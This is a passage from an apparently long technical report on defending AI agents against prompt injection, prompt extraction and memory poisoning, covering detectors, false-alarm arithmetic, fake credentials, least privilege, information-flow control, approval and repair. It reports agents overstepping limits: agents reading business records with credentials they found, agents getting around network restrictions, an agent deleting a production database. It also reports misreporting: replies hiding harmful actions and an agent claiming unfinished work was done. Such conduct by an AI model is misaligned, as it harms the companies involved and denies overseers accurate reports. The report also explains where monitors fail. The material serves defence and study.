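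However, Dziemian and colleagues had no comparison group of attackers without this information, so the high failure rate does not show whether the information helped. The information would have made attacks about ten times as effective if such a group had succeeded in 0.3% of attempts, but no more effective if the group had succeeded in 3%.

Among the competition's successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues also identified 63 with nearly identical wording, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The persuasive part of these attacks evidently did not depend on the details of the application. But the organisers had told participants which tool call to aim for, and someone attacking a real product would have to find that out.

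A leaked prompt therefore probably helps an attacker choose a target more than it helps them persuade the model. If so, a leak would matter most for a company's own agent with unusual internal tools and least for a popular coding agent whose tools anyone can observe.

#### A comparison that would settle it

Researchers could answer the question by randomly varying what attackers know about the same agents. Each attacker would get one of four things in each scenario:

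- no information beyond what an ordinary user can see
- a list of the agent's tools
- the real system prompt
- a realistic but false prompt of similar length

The false prompt would show whether the real content helps attackers or whether they try harder when they believe they have inside information. All attackers would have the same harmful goal, such as sending a particular file to an outside address, but nobody would tell them which tool call achieves it, because that is the most useful information a leak might contain.

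Each attacker should work under all four conditions, in different scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results, and if most such participants were in one group, the comparison would mainly measure their skill. The researchers should record the number of attempts an attacker needs as well as the success rate, because a leak may save time without making a new attack possible.

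The sample size formula used above for behavioural drift gives a rough estimate of how many attempts the comparison would need. If 3% of attempts succeed without the prompt and 6% succeed with it, about 750 attempts per condition would probably reveal the difference. Detecting a rise from 3% to 4% would take about 5,300 per condition. These figures are small compared with the number of attempts in the competition, though the real numbers would be higher because attempts by the same person are not independent. Gray Swan has rerun the competition several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so a future round could include the comparison.

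If attackers did as well with the tool list alone as with the whole prompt, hiding the rest of the prompt would protect the developer's work from copying but do little to prevent attacks on users.

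## Detecting a partial compromise

If an attacker gets the office assistant to copy a stranger into one reply, the company may never find out. The mail server accepts the message because the assistant has permission to send email. The supplier gets an answer, so the employee's task succeeds. The assistant's summary may also leave out the extra recipient. In the Gray Swan competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies hid about half of its harmful actions. The attack also produces none of the failed logins, crashes or user complaints that often alert security teams to a break-in.

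Some evidence from real organisations suggests that such access goes unnoticed. In October 2026, India's national computer emergency response team (CERT-In) reported that AI agents under research and evaluation had exceeded their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data, in the live systems of Indian organisations. According to CERT-In's *Advisories*, the agents used credentials and connection settings that they found in application configuration, public code repositories and permissive cloud roles. None of the affected organisations noticed the incidents, which came to light because the model providers reviewed their own records and disclosed what they found.

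These cases show that an agent can read confidential records with a working credential without setting off an alarm. They are weak evidence of how often a company misses a compromise of its own agent, because no attacker had hijacked these agents and they did not work for the organisations whose records they read. The cases are also a selected group, since an organisation that noticed an intruder might have dealt with it in another way.

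The same advisory describes criminals who used openly available AI hacking tools against Indian companies. These tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours, so a weekly log review would come too late.

### Marker strings and text overlap

A developer can put a random marker string in the system prompt and have ordinary software search every reply for it. False alarms are very rare because normal replies are very unlikely to contain the marker, and the search takes almost no computing power. It catches a word-for-word copy of the passage around the marker, but misses leaks of other passages and a paraphrase of the whole prompt.

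A text overlap filter compares each reply with the entire prompt, so it doesn't depend on one passage. The developer has to choose how much overlap to allow. A strict limit blocks the office assistant whenever it correctly quotes a confidentiality rule to an employee, while a loose limit lets through a ten-word line containing a password.

Nayan and colleagues tested a filter of this type on four small open models against two automated attacks that revise their queries based on the model's replies. The filter stopped most complete copies of the prompt but let a lot of its text through. The exact match score, where 1 means that every attack recovered the whole prompt, fell from between 0.73 and 0.95 without a defence to between 0.00 and 0.19 with the filter. The ROUGE-L score, which measures shared wording, fell from at least 0.91 to between 0.34 and 0.66.

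### Patterns across a series of queries

An attacker who pieces a prompt together from several replies may never send a message that looks like an attack. AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for the connection between such messages. It sees only the user's queries, not the system prompt or the replies, and works in four steps:

1. A classifier gives each query a risk score from 0 to 1. AdvGuard blocks a query that scores above 0.8.
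2. AdvGuard converts each remaining query into an embedding and links it to the most similar earlier query in the session, if the two are similar enough. The researchers set this threshold using 10,000 ordinary queries.
3. Linked queries form groups. When a group reaches 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high.
4. A small neural network examines how the links in a suspicious group are arranged. If it classifies the group as an extraction attempt, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in that session.

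The total similarity of a group C is

s_C = Σ w_ij

where w_ij is the similarity between two linked queries and the sum covers every link in the group. The fourth step is necessary because an employee who spends an afternoon redrafting a letter also produces a large group of similar queries. The sum also can't distinguish a chain of queries, each resembling the one before, from a cluster in which they all resemble the same query. In a test on real conversations from the WildChat dataset, the neural network reduced false alarms from 6.70% to 3.18% without missing any attacks.

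#### Detection and false alarms

The researchers mixed attacks with five kinds of harmless traffic: maths problems, sentences for sentiment analysis, reading comprehension questions, general instructions and the harmless part of a safety dataset. The attacks came from four families. One paraphrases its requests, PromptFuzz mutates known attacks, PLeak optimises its queries automatically, and LeakAgent is an AI agent trained to extract private text. The table gives the share of attack queries that AdvGuard and two existing detectors caught, as a range across the five kinds of traffic:

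| | AdvGuard | LLM Guard | Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 91.1–100% | 92.0–96.4% | 94.5–96.9% |
| PromptFuzz | 93.3–99.9% | 92.8–94.5% | 91.0–94.7% |
| PLeak | 94.4–98.7% | 77.3–78.5% | 56.7–57.4% |
| LeakAgent | 94.1–99.5% | 71.3–72.4% | 34.9–35.5% |
| False alarms, all families | 0–3.40% | 0.68–7.01% | 3.35–12.51% |

Detectors that judge each message separately work about as well as AdvGuard against paraphrasing, and sometimes better. AdvGuard, which looks at the whole series of messages, does better against PLeak and LeakAgent. The comparison somewhat favours AdvGuard, because the researchers trained it for this task and used the other two detectors as released. But AdvGuard also caught 99.98% of attacks on average when they left the tested attack family out of its training.

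The paper's combined accuracy scores are less reliable than its detection and false-alarm rates. The researchers say that one query in ten was an attack. With a false-alarm rate of 3.40%, about 23% of alerts would be false even if AdvGuard caught every attack, but the reported F1 score for that test, 98.11%, implies that only about 4% were. Either the test contained more attacks than stated or the figures come from different samples.

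People naturally ask follow-up questions, so harmless conversations are harder to tell apart from attacks than a series of unrelated questions is. On three sets of real or realistic conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.34% to 3.42% of harmless queries.

#### Remaining leakage

The researchers also placed AdvGuard between the two automated attackers, PLeak and LeakAgent, and the four open models. These are the ranges across all eight combinations, with PromptKeeper, the defence that regenerates suspicious replies, for comparison:

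| Score | No defence | AdvGuard | PromptKeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.73–0.95 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Substring match | 0.74–0.98 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.81–0.99 | 0.02–0.25 | 0.01–0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.91–0.98 | 0.12–0.52 | 0.12–0.37 |

AdvGuard almost eliminated complete copies of the prompt. The 0.52 comes from LeakAgent's attack on Qwen 2.5, which still recovered a fair amount of the prompt's wording. PromptKeeper did slightly better overall, but it requires access to the prompt and control over the replies. AdvGuard requires neither and adds about 33 milliseconds per query.

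AdvGuard doesn't examine replies, so an alert indicates only a suspected attempt to extract the prompt. A security team would have to read the replies to find out whether it succeeded. AdvGuard also gives less protection in short sessions, where only the classifier in the first step is active, and it can't detect requests that arrive in tool results, such as Alibaba Cloud's. The test models were small and old (one was GPT-2, from 2019), and all the prompts were in English.

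### Tool calls checked against the task

A monitor can compare each tool call with what the user asked for, ideally before the harness runs it. Pan and colleagues mention two systems of this kind, MAGE and Safiron. The method works best when the mismatch is obvious. If an employee asks for a summary and the assistant prepares an email to a stranger, the monitor can detect the mismatch from the request and the call alone.

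The monitor works less well when the task calls for the tool and the attacker has changed only an argument. In Pan and colleagues' airline example, the user wanted to book a flight, so the task calls for a payment. The call is harmful only because the payment address belongs to the attacker, and the monitor can't detect this without a list of legitimate addresses. It would also need the approval record to detect an order sent too early.

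Vague requests cause a similar difficulty. When an employee tells the assistant to "deal with the request in Maria's email", the monitor has to read the email to know which tool calls make sense. If the monitor is a language model, text planted in the email could mislead it too. A monitor that reads only the employee's words avoids this risk, but almost any call might fit such a broad instruction.

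Tool-call monitoring also misses pure influence, such as a biased ranking, because the calls may be the same as in a fair comparison.

### Changes in behaviour traced to a memory

DriftGuard uses a trained model to predict what a replay would show, so it can trace drift to a memory while an agent is running. Before the agent acts, the 7-billion-parameter model takes the task, the session so far and the retrieved memories as input. For each memory, it estimates four probabilities, one for each part of the drift score, and uses the highest as the memory's risk.

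#### Detection results

Pan and colleagues tested DriftGuard on three benchmarks with three different agents. For the agent that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, DriftGuard caught between 48% and 73% of the memories that caused drift when they allowed it to flag 10% of the harmless ones. The best alternative was Claude Opus 5, which judged the same memories after seeing a few examples.

| Benchmark | Memories that caused drift | Caught by DriftGuard | Caught by Claude Opus 5 | Share of DriftGuard's alerts that were correct |
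|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% | 46% |
| MINJA | 6.4% | 66.8% | 53.2% | 31% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55.2% | 39.8% | 19% |

A much smaller model therefore beat a leading general-purpose one, probably because it had learned from replays. DriftGuard also depends heavily on information about what the agent is doing. Its average precision on AgentPoison, which summarises performance across all thresholds, fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when the session history was removed and to 0.39 when it was shuffled. A note about payments may be harmless in one task and harmful in another, so a scan of the memory store alone would miss many harmful notes.

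DriftGuard missed at least a quarter of the drift-causing memories in every test, and most of its alerts were false. Such alerts would be a poor basis for calling an analyst, but they only prompt another model to rewrite the flagged memory without the suspicious part. A false alarm usually wastes a little time and perhaps removes some useful detail, so the researchers could set the alarm threshold very low, at an estimated risk of 3% to 9%. With these settings, attacks succeeded 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 20% to 77% without a defence, and the agents completed more of their legitimate tasks.

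However, when the researchers lowered the threshold to almost zero, DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory and the agents failed many more tasks.

#### Running cost

The researchers measured the additional cost of four defences on 100 tasks:

| Defence | Added time per task | Added tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| DriftGuard | 1.52 seconds | 986 |
| A-MemGuard | 6.19 seconds | 2,603 |
| A language model that audits each memory | 8.53 seconds | 3,127 |
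| SMSR, which runs the agent repeatedly | 17.24 seconds | 1,842 |

DriftGuard spends about 80% of its time rewriting memories and 20% scoring them. Direct replay took roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard. These figures exclude the replays needed to train the model. A developer might have to repeat those replays for a new kind of work, since Pan and colleagues don't guarantee that the method remains safe outside the areas they tested.

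### False alarms when attacks are rare

In these benchmarks, between 4% and 11% of memories caused drift. Attacks on a real agent are probably much rarer, so a larger share of a detector's alerts would be false alarms.

Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls a day, of which 20 are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious calls raises 18 true alerts. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,980 calls, it raises about 5,000 false alerts, so only about one in 279 of the alerts the security team receives is real.

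In general, let π be the share of calls that are malicious, r the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate. The probability that an alert is real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When attacks are this rare, f matters far more than r. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add two true alerts a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.01% would remove about 4,900 false ones:

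| False-alarm rate | True alerts | All alerts | Probability that an alert is real | Time to review at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 18 | about 34,017 | 0.05% | 2,835 hours |
| 0.5% | 18 | about 5,018 | 0.36% | 418 hours |
| 0.01% | 18 | about 118 | 15% | 10 hours |

The first row uses AdvGuard's highest false-alarm rate in mixed traffic. AdvGuard checks user queries rather than tool calls, so the row only illustrates the scale. Even so, a rate that looks low in a paper could require hundreds of analysts. One or two people could manage only the workload in the last row.

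It is also hard to prove that a detector is this accurate. If a test on n harmless calls produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer needs about 30,000 harmless calls without a false alarm, and those calls have to resemble the company's traffic.

A company can also combine detectors. Suppose a second, slower check examines the 5,018 alerts, catches 90% of the real attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless calls. About 16 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, which is nearly as good as the last row of the table. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless calls, most of the false alerts will remain.

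Detectors generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them, so the 90% in this example may also be optimistic.

### Fake credentials

A fake credential produces few false alarms. It looks like a working password or key but gives access to nothing of value, and any attempt to use it alerts its owner. Since no legitimate task requires it, almost every alert is worth investigating, even when attacks are rare.

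The alert can come quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers on which a security researcher put fake keys for Amazon's cloud service. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys from one decoy, and within ten seconds someone tried to use them to run an AI model at the owner's expense. The same operator took 53 keys in six days and also searched for the configuration files of AI coding tools. The operator took the keys directly from the servers, not through an agent, so the case shows how well the alarm works and how fast thieves can act, but not how often agents leak.

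For the office assistant, a developer could put one fake password in the system prompt and a different one among the company documents. If someone tried the password from the prompt, the security team would know that the prompt had leaked. This would work even if the thief copied the prompt from a database, as happened at McKinsey.

A fake credential can't expose an attacker who takes only the finance handbook, sends one unwanted email or shifts a recommendation. It also triggers no alert until someone uses it, and a thief may wait months or never try. An alert doesn't always mean an attack, because an agent trying hard to finish a task might find the password and use it, much as the agents in CERT-In's cases used credentials they came across. That would be an error rather than a compromise, but the company would still want to know.

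#### Two million prompts with traceable secrets

The security company Dragos used the same idea to test the companies that run AI models for others. Between July and November 2026, a team led by HD Moore sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets such as a key to an empty cloud account, a password or a unique web address. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that each secret appeared in only one prompt, sent to one provider, so any use of it would show where it had leaked.

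The security newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that third parties opened some of the web addresses and used some of the cloud keys that researchers had fed to AI. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that intruders broke into three providers and that services ignored zero data retention, a setting meant to stop providers from keeping prompts. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that none of the three providers knew about the intruders until Dragos contacted them, although the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. OpenRouter, which passes its customers' prompts to many such providers, then removed three of them from its platform and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints. It said that its own systems had not been compromised.

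The two million is the number of prompts that Dragos sent, not the number that leaked. The extent of the theft is hard to estimate because a thief who read a prompt but ignored the secret would have left no trace.

This test shows another way an agent's private text can leak. A company that rents a model sends its provider the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the tool results at every step. An intruder at the provider can read all of this while the agent behaves normally, and neither AdvGuard nor a monitor on the agent's tool calls would detect the intrusion. A fake credential in the context might reveal it if the intruder tried to use the credential. The results don't show how often prompt injection succeeds, because nobody in the test manipulated an agent.

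## Limiting and repairing the damage

Detection often comes too late to prevent harm, so a company also has to limit in advance what a compromised agent can reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a practitioner's account of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The practitioner could not recover the backups because the agent's credentials also gave access to the backup store. The account is self-reported, but any company can check whether its agents have the same weakness.

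### Blast radius

An agent's blast radius is everything that one mistake or compromise can reach before someone has to authorise a further step. According to Jarmak, it depends on the agent's credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools, delegated tokens and any other service that will act on its behalf.

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had restricted its agents' direct internet connections. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents got around the restriction through a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests for them.

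Withdrawing the office assistant's permission to send outside email reduces the blast radius of a compromise. Telling the assistant in its system prompt never to email strangers may make harm less likely, but the harm can be just as large when it happens, because the mail server still accepts messages to them.

#### A formal definition

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines blast radius for agents that delegate work to other agents. Each resource r has a weight from 0 to 1, written blast(r), for the damage its misuse could do. Each session has a budget, and software outside the model deducts from it before every action. The blast radius of agent i is

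BR(i) = { r ∈ R(i) : blast(r) ≤ β_max(i) − β_used(i) }

where R(i) is the set of resources the agent has permission to use, β_max(i) is its budget and β_used(i) is the amount already spent. In words, the agent can reach any permitted resource whose weight fits into the remaining budget.

Suppose the office assistant has a budget of 0.5 and permission to use three resources:

| Resource | Weight | At the start (0.5 left) | After one use of the drive (0.1 left) |
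|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 0.1 | Within reach | Within reach |
| Shared drive | 0.4 | Within reach | Out of reach |
| External email | 0.6 | Out of reach | Out of reach |

One use of external email would exceed the whole budget, so the assistant can't use it in this session. After the assistant uses the drive once, it can use only the mailbox, and doing so once exhausts the budget.

Muruaga proves that a delegated agent's blast radius never exceeds its delegator's, provided that the agent gets no permission its delegator lacks, has no larger a budget, and inherits the amount its delegator has already used. The delegator could therefore do anything the delegated agent can do. Without the last rule, an agent that had nearly used up its budget could hand the task to a helper with a full one. Muruaga also suggests cutting the budget to 70% at each handover. A helper that the assistant called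 at the start would then have 0.35, enough for the mailbox but not for the drive.

The guarantee is only as good as the weights. If the company had given external email a weight of 0.3, a hijacked assistant could send a stranger a confidential file as its first action, and the theorem would still hold. Muruaga proposes calculating each weight as

blast(r) = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

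with each factor between 0 and 1. In a sample calculation, external email scores 0.7, 1.0 and 0.5, which gives a weight of 0.78. A company that rated the scope at 0.1 and the sensitivity at 0.2 would get 0.48, and external email would fit into the budget. Both ratings are judgements that reasonable people could make differently.

### Least privilege for each task

Under least privilege, an agent has only the permissions its current task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Jarmak recommends the following procedure:

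1. The agent starts with read-only access.
2. When it needs to change something, it requests one named action on one target.
3. A person or a separate piece of software approves or refuses the request.
4. The permission expires after the call.

Read-only access still lets an agent disclose whatever it reads, so the company has to restrict reading as well. Jarmak argues that no credential available to the agent, even temporarily, should allow it to delete or alter backups.

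In practice, permissions are rarely limited to what a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. The paper also describes a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one repository. The task takes two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open.

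Agents do not reliably choose the narrower tool. In another study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The researchers propose showing the agent a price for each permission and letting it give up those it no longer needs, but they have not tested this.

Progent, a system from 2025, enforces least privilege with a written policy for each tool. Muruaga reports the developers' results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and workplace chat tasks. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when Progent generated the policies itself and never when people wrote them. In Muruaga's own test of an earlier version with handwritten policies, the agent completed 88.5% of office tasks, compared with 96.2% without any defence, and 59.7% of banking tasks, compared with 68.8%.

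### Least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviewing permissions one by one misses two sources of power. An agent with no access to sensitive data may have authority to approve someone else's access. Several agents with modest permissions may achieve something together that none could do alone.

Suppose one agent writes the evidence for a review, and a second agent reads that evidence to decide whether to release a file to the first. Although each agent's permissions are sensible for its job, an attacker who controls the first agent can write evidence that gets its request for the file approved.

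To measure how much of a company an agent's power spans, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree and defines the distance between actions a and b on different resources as

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with 0 for the whole company, and F rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to a division one level below the top. With F = 1.75, the distance between an action in Finance and one in Engineering is about 0.22. If two resources share only the whole company, the distance is about 0.88. Parisel also calls this distance a blast radius, although it compares two actions rather than listing what an agent can reach.

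A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- **Limited span.** No two actions available to an agent, directly or through agents it can influence, are further apart than a set limit.
- **Authorised influence.** The company has explicitly allowed every significant link through which one agent can influence another.
- **No dangerous combinations.** No agent can influence the agent that approves its access, or both approve another agent's access and influence what that agent does. Influence also must not connect parts of the company that are meant to stay separate.

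In a version of the review example, a check of each agent's span alone would pass both agents, whose maximum span is about 0.22, well below the limit of 0.5, but they fail the last condition.

The theory hasn't been tested empirically yet, and applying it requires an accurate map of a company's resources, approvals and agents. It also assigns a distance of zero to reading a file and deleting the same file. It can therefore supplement least privilege but not replace it.

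### Tracking where data came from

An agent with few permissions may still need both to read a confidential file and to send email. Information-flow control restricts what the agent can do with the data after reading it. CaMeL and FIDES are two of the best-known designs.

FIDES attaches labels to the agent's whole context, as *SPA* (2026) explains:

1. Each piece of information has one label for how confidential it is and another for how far to trust it.
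2. The context becomes as confidential as its most confidential item and as untrusted as its least trusted item.
3. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares these labels with the policy and blocks forbidden calls.

After the office assistant reads a supplier's email, its context is untrusted, so the software could block a payment. Reading the finance handbook makes its context confidential, so the software could block an email to an outsider. FIDES can also keep untrusted text out of the main model's context by storing it in a variable.

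CaMeL separates planning from reading:

1. One model turns the user's request into a short program.
2. An isolated model reads the outside text and extracts the values the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the policy.

If the employee asks the assistant to answer a supplier, the program might find the email, extract the question, search the handbook and send a reply. An instruction hidden in the email could corrupt the extracted question, but it could not add a payment to the program. If the reply included a passage that only employees may see, the interpreter would block the reply. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits email, where a planted instruction could still make the assistant send secrets in a plausible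 message.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports gaps in CaMeL's defences. An agent built on similar principles could complete some kinds of task only with weaker protection.

#### When everything becomes confidential

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output. A cautious system must therefore assume that all of them did, and after a few steps it may treat everything as both confidential and untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. The usual remedy is a controlled exception, such as permission to release one figure from a confidential report, but someone has to decide when an exception is safe.

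Dividing the work between agents also helps. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools to particular agents reduces the loss of usefulness. Using more agents slows the spread of labels, but if every agent can contact every other, the number of connections to monitor grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, from 10 for five agents to 190 for 20. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a multi-agent successor to CaMeL that keeps trusted instructions and tool results in separate channels between agents. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that searches for a permitted alternative when the policy blocks a step.

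#### Protection and cost

Muruaga simulated a simple form of information-flow control on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks. The control cut the success rate of data-theft attacks from 100% to 1.7%, but 59.2% of attacks meant to cause direct harm still succeeded. The simulation tracked only the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, so its results don't reliably show how much protection the full CaMeL or FIDES systems would give.

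*Flowsh* (2026) measures the extra time and tokens an agent uses when information-flow control is extended to its command shell. Compared with a lax configuration, information-gathering tasks took 25% longer and used 55% more tokens, while command-line tasks took 34% longer and used 24% more. These averages cover only completed tasks, so they exclude any tasks that the restrictions blocked.

### Forbidding dangerous combinations

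A simpler rule, suggested by Willison's lethal trifecta, is that no session should combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The software only has to record which of the three a session has already involved and block the third after two, without tracking individual passages through the model.

Parkinson and colleagues build this rule into their proposal. A session keeps its history even after the agent gives up a permission, because what the agent read is still in its context. They also make permissions more expensive as a session approaches the limit, multiplying the price by

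1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the three elements that would be present. The multiplier is 1.5 with one element and 3 with two. The software refuses any request that would add the third.

Muruaga forbids pairs of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside. The software assigns each tool to a type of action, records the types used so far, and blocks any call that would complete a forbidden pair. It also forbids some longer sequences, such as reading a secret, writing it to another file and sending that file to a colleague.

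#### A test that assumes the model has failed

Muruaga tested these rules separately from the model's own resistance by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The test covered 609 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo and also used a rule that compares each action with the task the user declared at the start.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Success with the rules |
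|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the area | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The forbidden combinations did most of the work against theft, while the comparison with the declared task limited the other two.

The 0% result depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list in the InjecAgent test, successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. Muruaga also wrote the rules for these benchmarks and corrected faulty rules before the final runs, so the rules may work better against the test attacks than against new ones.

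An attack that reads data in one session and sends it in another also gets through, because the software starts a new record for each session. This is a serious gap for an agent with long-term memory. The office assistant could save a confidential figure on Monday and email it on Tuesday.

### Human approval

An approval step lets an agent take a risky action only if a person agrees. Muruaga scores each action by its irreversibility, its potential damage and the sensitivity of the data, and requires approval above a threshold. An approval is valid once, and only for the exact action and arguments the person saw. If planted text later changes the recipient of an email, the old approval no longer applies.

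Muruaga measured how much usefulness approval restores. In one set of runs, the software refused every action that needed approval. In the other, it simulated a person who granted it. These are the shares of tasks completed in AgentDojo:

| Area | No defence | Approval refused | Approval granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
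| Workplace chat | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall, the loss was 13.9 percentage points without approval and 8.6 with it. No real people took part, so the experiment measures how much approval adds to usefulness but not how well people would spot an attack.

People may approve an agent's requests too readily. Parkinson and colleagues report that users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that the users were careless. However, someone who keeps seeing harmless requests has less and less reason to read the next one closely.

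To reduce approval fatigue, Jarmak proposes asking for approval less often and showing more information each time. A person could approve a whole plan for updating one service, while deletions and changes to credentials would still need separate approval. Each approval request should show the exact action, its target, its arguments and the evidence for it. The agent's own explanation is not enough because, as Truong-Le and colleagues note, a compromised agent can give misleading reasons or spread a harmful action over several innocent-looking steps.

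Muruaga suggests setting the threshold so that fewer than 15% of actions need approval. For an assistant that makes 200 tool calls a day, that could still mean almost 30 approval requests a day. Many companies would therefore need a lower percentage.

### Is the lost usefulness worth it?

A company may object that these controls make its agent worse at everyday work to stop rare attacks. Whether the objection holds depends on how rare the attacks are and how much harm they do.

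Suppose the controls cause 86 extra failures per 1,000 tasks, in line with the 8.6 points above, and each failure costs €5 of an employee's time, for a total of €430. If one task in 10,000 would otherwise meet a successful attack costing €50,000, the controls save €5,000 per 1,000 tasks and are clearly worthwhile. If only one task in a million would, they save €50 per 1,000 tasks, which is less than they cost.

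A company can improve this balance by using strict controls only where the harm would be large. For example, the assistant could search public web pages freely in one session and handle payroll under tight restrictions in another. The company should measure the loss on its own tasks, because it ranged from zero in travel to 13 points in workplace chat, even with approval.

### Harm within permitted actions

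Controls on permissions and combinations do little against an attacker who needs only one action that the agent is already allowed to take. In the InjecAgent test, 60.4% of the 510 attacks that did harm directly got past Muruaga's rules. In AgentDojo, 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's task. For example, if the user wanted a calendar entry, the rules could not separate the attacker's entry from the right one.

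Muruaga replies that the design was never meant to judge individual arguments and that companies should add other checks for this. The finance agent's software could allow payments only to accounts that a person has verified. Defining narrower types of action would also help, for example by treating a calendar entry with outside guests separately from a private one.

These checks work when the company can specify what a legitimate action looks like, but no permission rule can establish whether supplier A is the best choice. For such decisions, the company can limit the amount at stake, for instance by capping the value of orders the assistant may place before a person compares the offers.

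### Repair after a compromise

Suppose a planted email has made the office assistant save false bank details for a supplier and send the finance handbook to a stranger. Repairing the damage takes six steps, and their order matters because careless cleanup can destroy evidence.

1. **Revoke credentials.** The company cancels the assistant's passwords, tokens and open sessions, including any it passed to other agents. A process that has supposedly stopped may still be running somewhere, so Jarmak recommends that the services themselves reject requests from a worker whose authority has ended.
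2. **Preserve logs.** Before deleting anything, the security team copies the tool calls, the retrieved documents and the memory. Muruaga's system stores in each log entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone could still cut off the newest entries unnoticed unless the company keeps the latest fingerprint elsewhere.
3. **Find and remove poisoned memories.** The team deletes the false bank details, the email they came from and any later notes that repeat them. This is easier if the company keeps the original records unchanged and builds the memory from them, with a source for every entry, as Jarmak recommends. The team can then rebuild the memory without the planted email.
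4. **Undo actions.** The team lists what the assistant did from the records of the mail server, the bank and the other services, and reverses what it can. The assistant's own account is not reliable enough. Jarmak describes an agent that declared a task complete when it had changed nothing. If a payment has no confirmation, someone must check with the bank before sending it again.
5. **Notify those affected.** This includes the supplier, anyone whose information was in the handbook, and colleagues whose own agents may have received the planted text.
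6. **Check before restarting.** The team tests the new permissions in both directions. A forbidden action must fail, an approved action must work, and similar but more destructive actions must still fail. The assistant should then start from the actual state of the files and accounts, because an old to-do list may be wrong.

#### What cannot be undone

Some harm remains even after a perfect clean-up:

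| Harm | What the company can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked password | Replace it | Anything the thief did before then |
| Leaked contract or medical record | Warn the people affected | The stranger's knowledge of it |
| Email to an outsider | Send a correction | The recipient's having read it |
| Fraudulent payment | Ask the bank to recall it | The loss, if the money has moved on |
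| Deleted data | Restore a separate backup | Any work since the last backup |
| Biased advice | Review the decisions based on it | Money spent or injuries suffered |

Safeguards against irreversible harm must apply before the agent acts, which is why Muruaga gives external email the maximum score for irreversibility.

### How much of this has anyone tested?

The November 2026 review by Truong-Le and colleagues found 452 safeguards in its 98 sources, and very few of them concern repair:

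| Type of safeguard | Purpose | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Keep hostile content out | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detective | Notice an attack | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Limit the damage | 48 | 10.6% |
| Corrective | Repair what the attack changed | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | Support the response afterwards | 2 | 0.4% |

The researchers also listed 660 pairs in which a source linked a safeguard to one of 284 attacks. Only 278 of these pairs, or 42%, were backed by a direct test. Among those, the researchers judged the protection strong in 32 (about 5% of all 660 pairs), partial in 107 and limited in 139.

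The other 382 safeguard claims may be correct, since an untested safeguard may still work. The review also counts only published research. Security teams have long experience of revoking passwords and restoring backups, and much of it would not appear in a search for papers on AI agents. Removing a false memory and all its copies is a newer problem, so the shortage of evidence matters more there.

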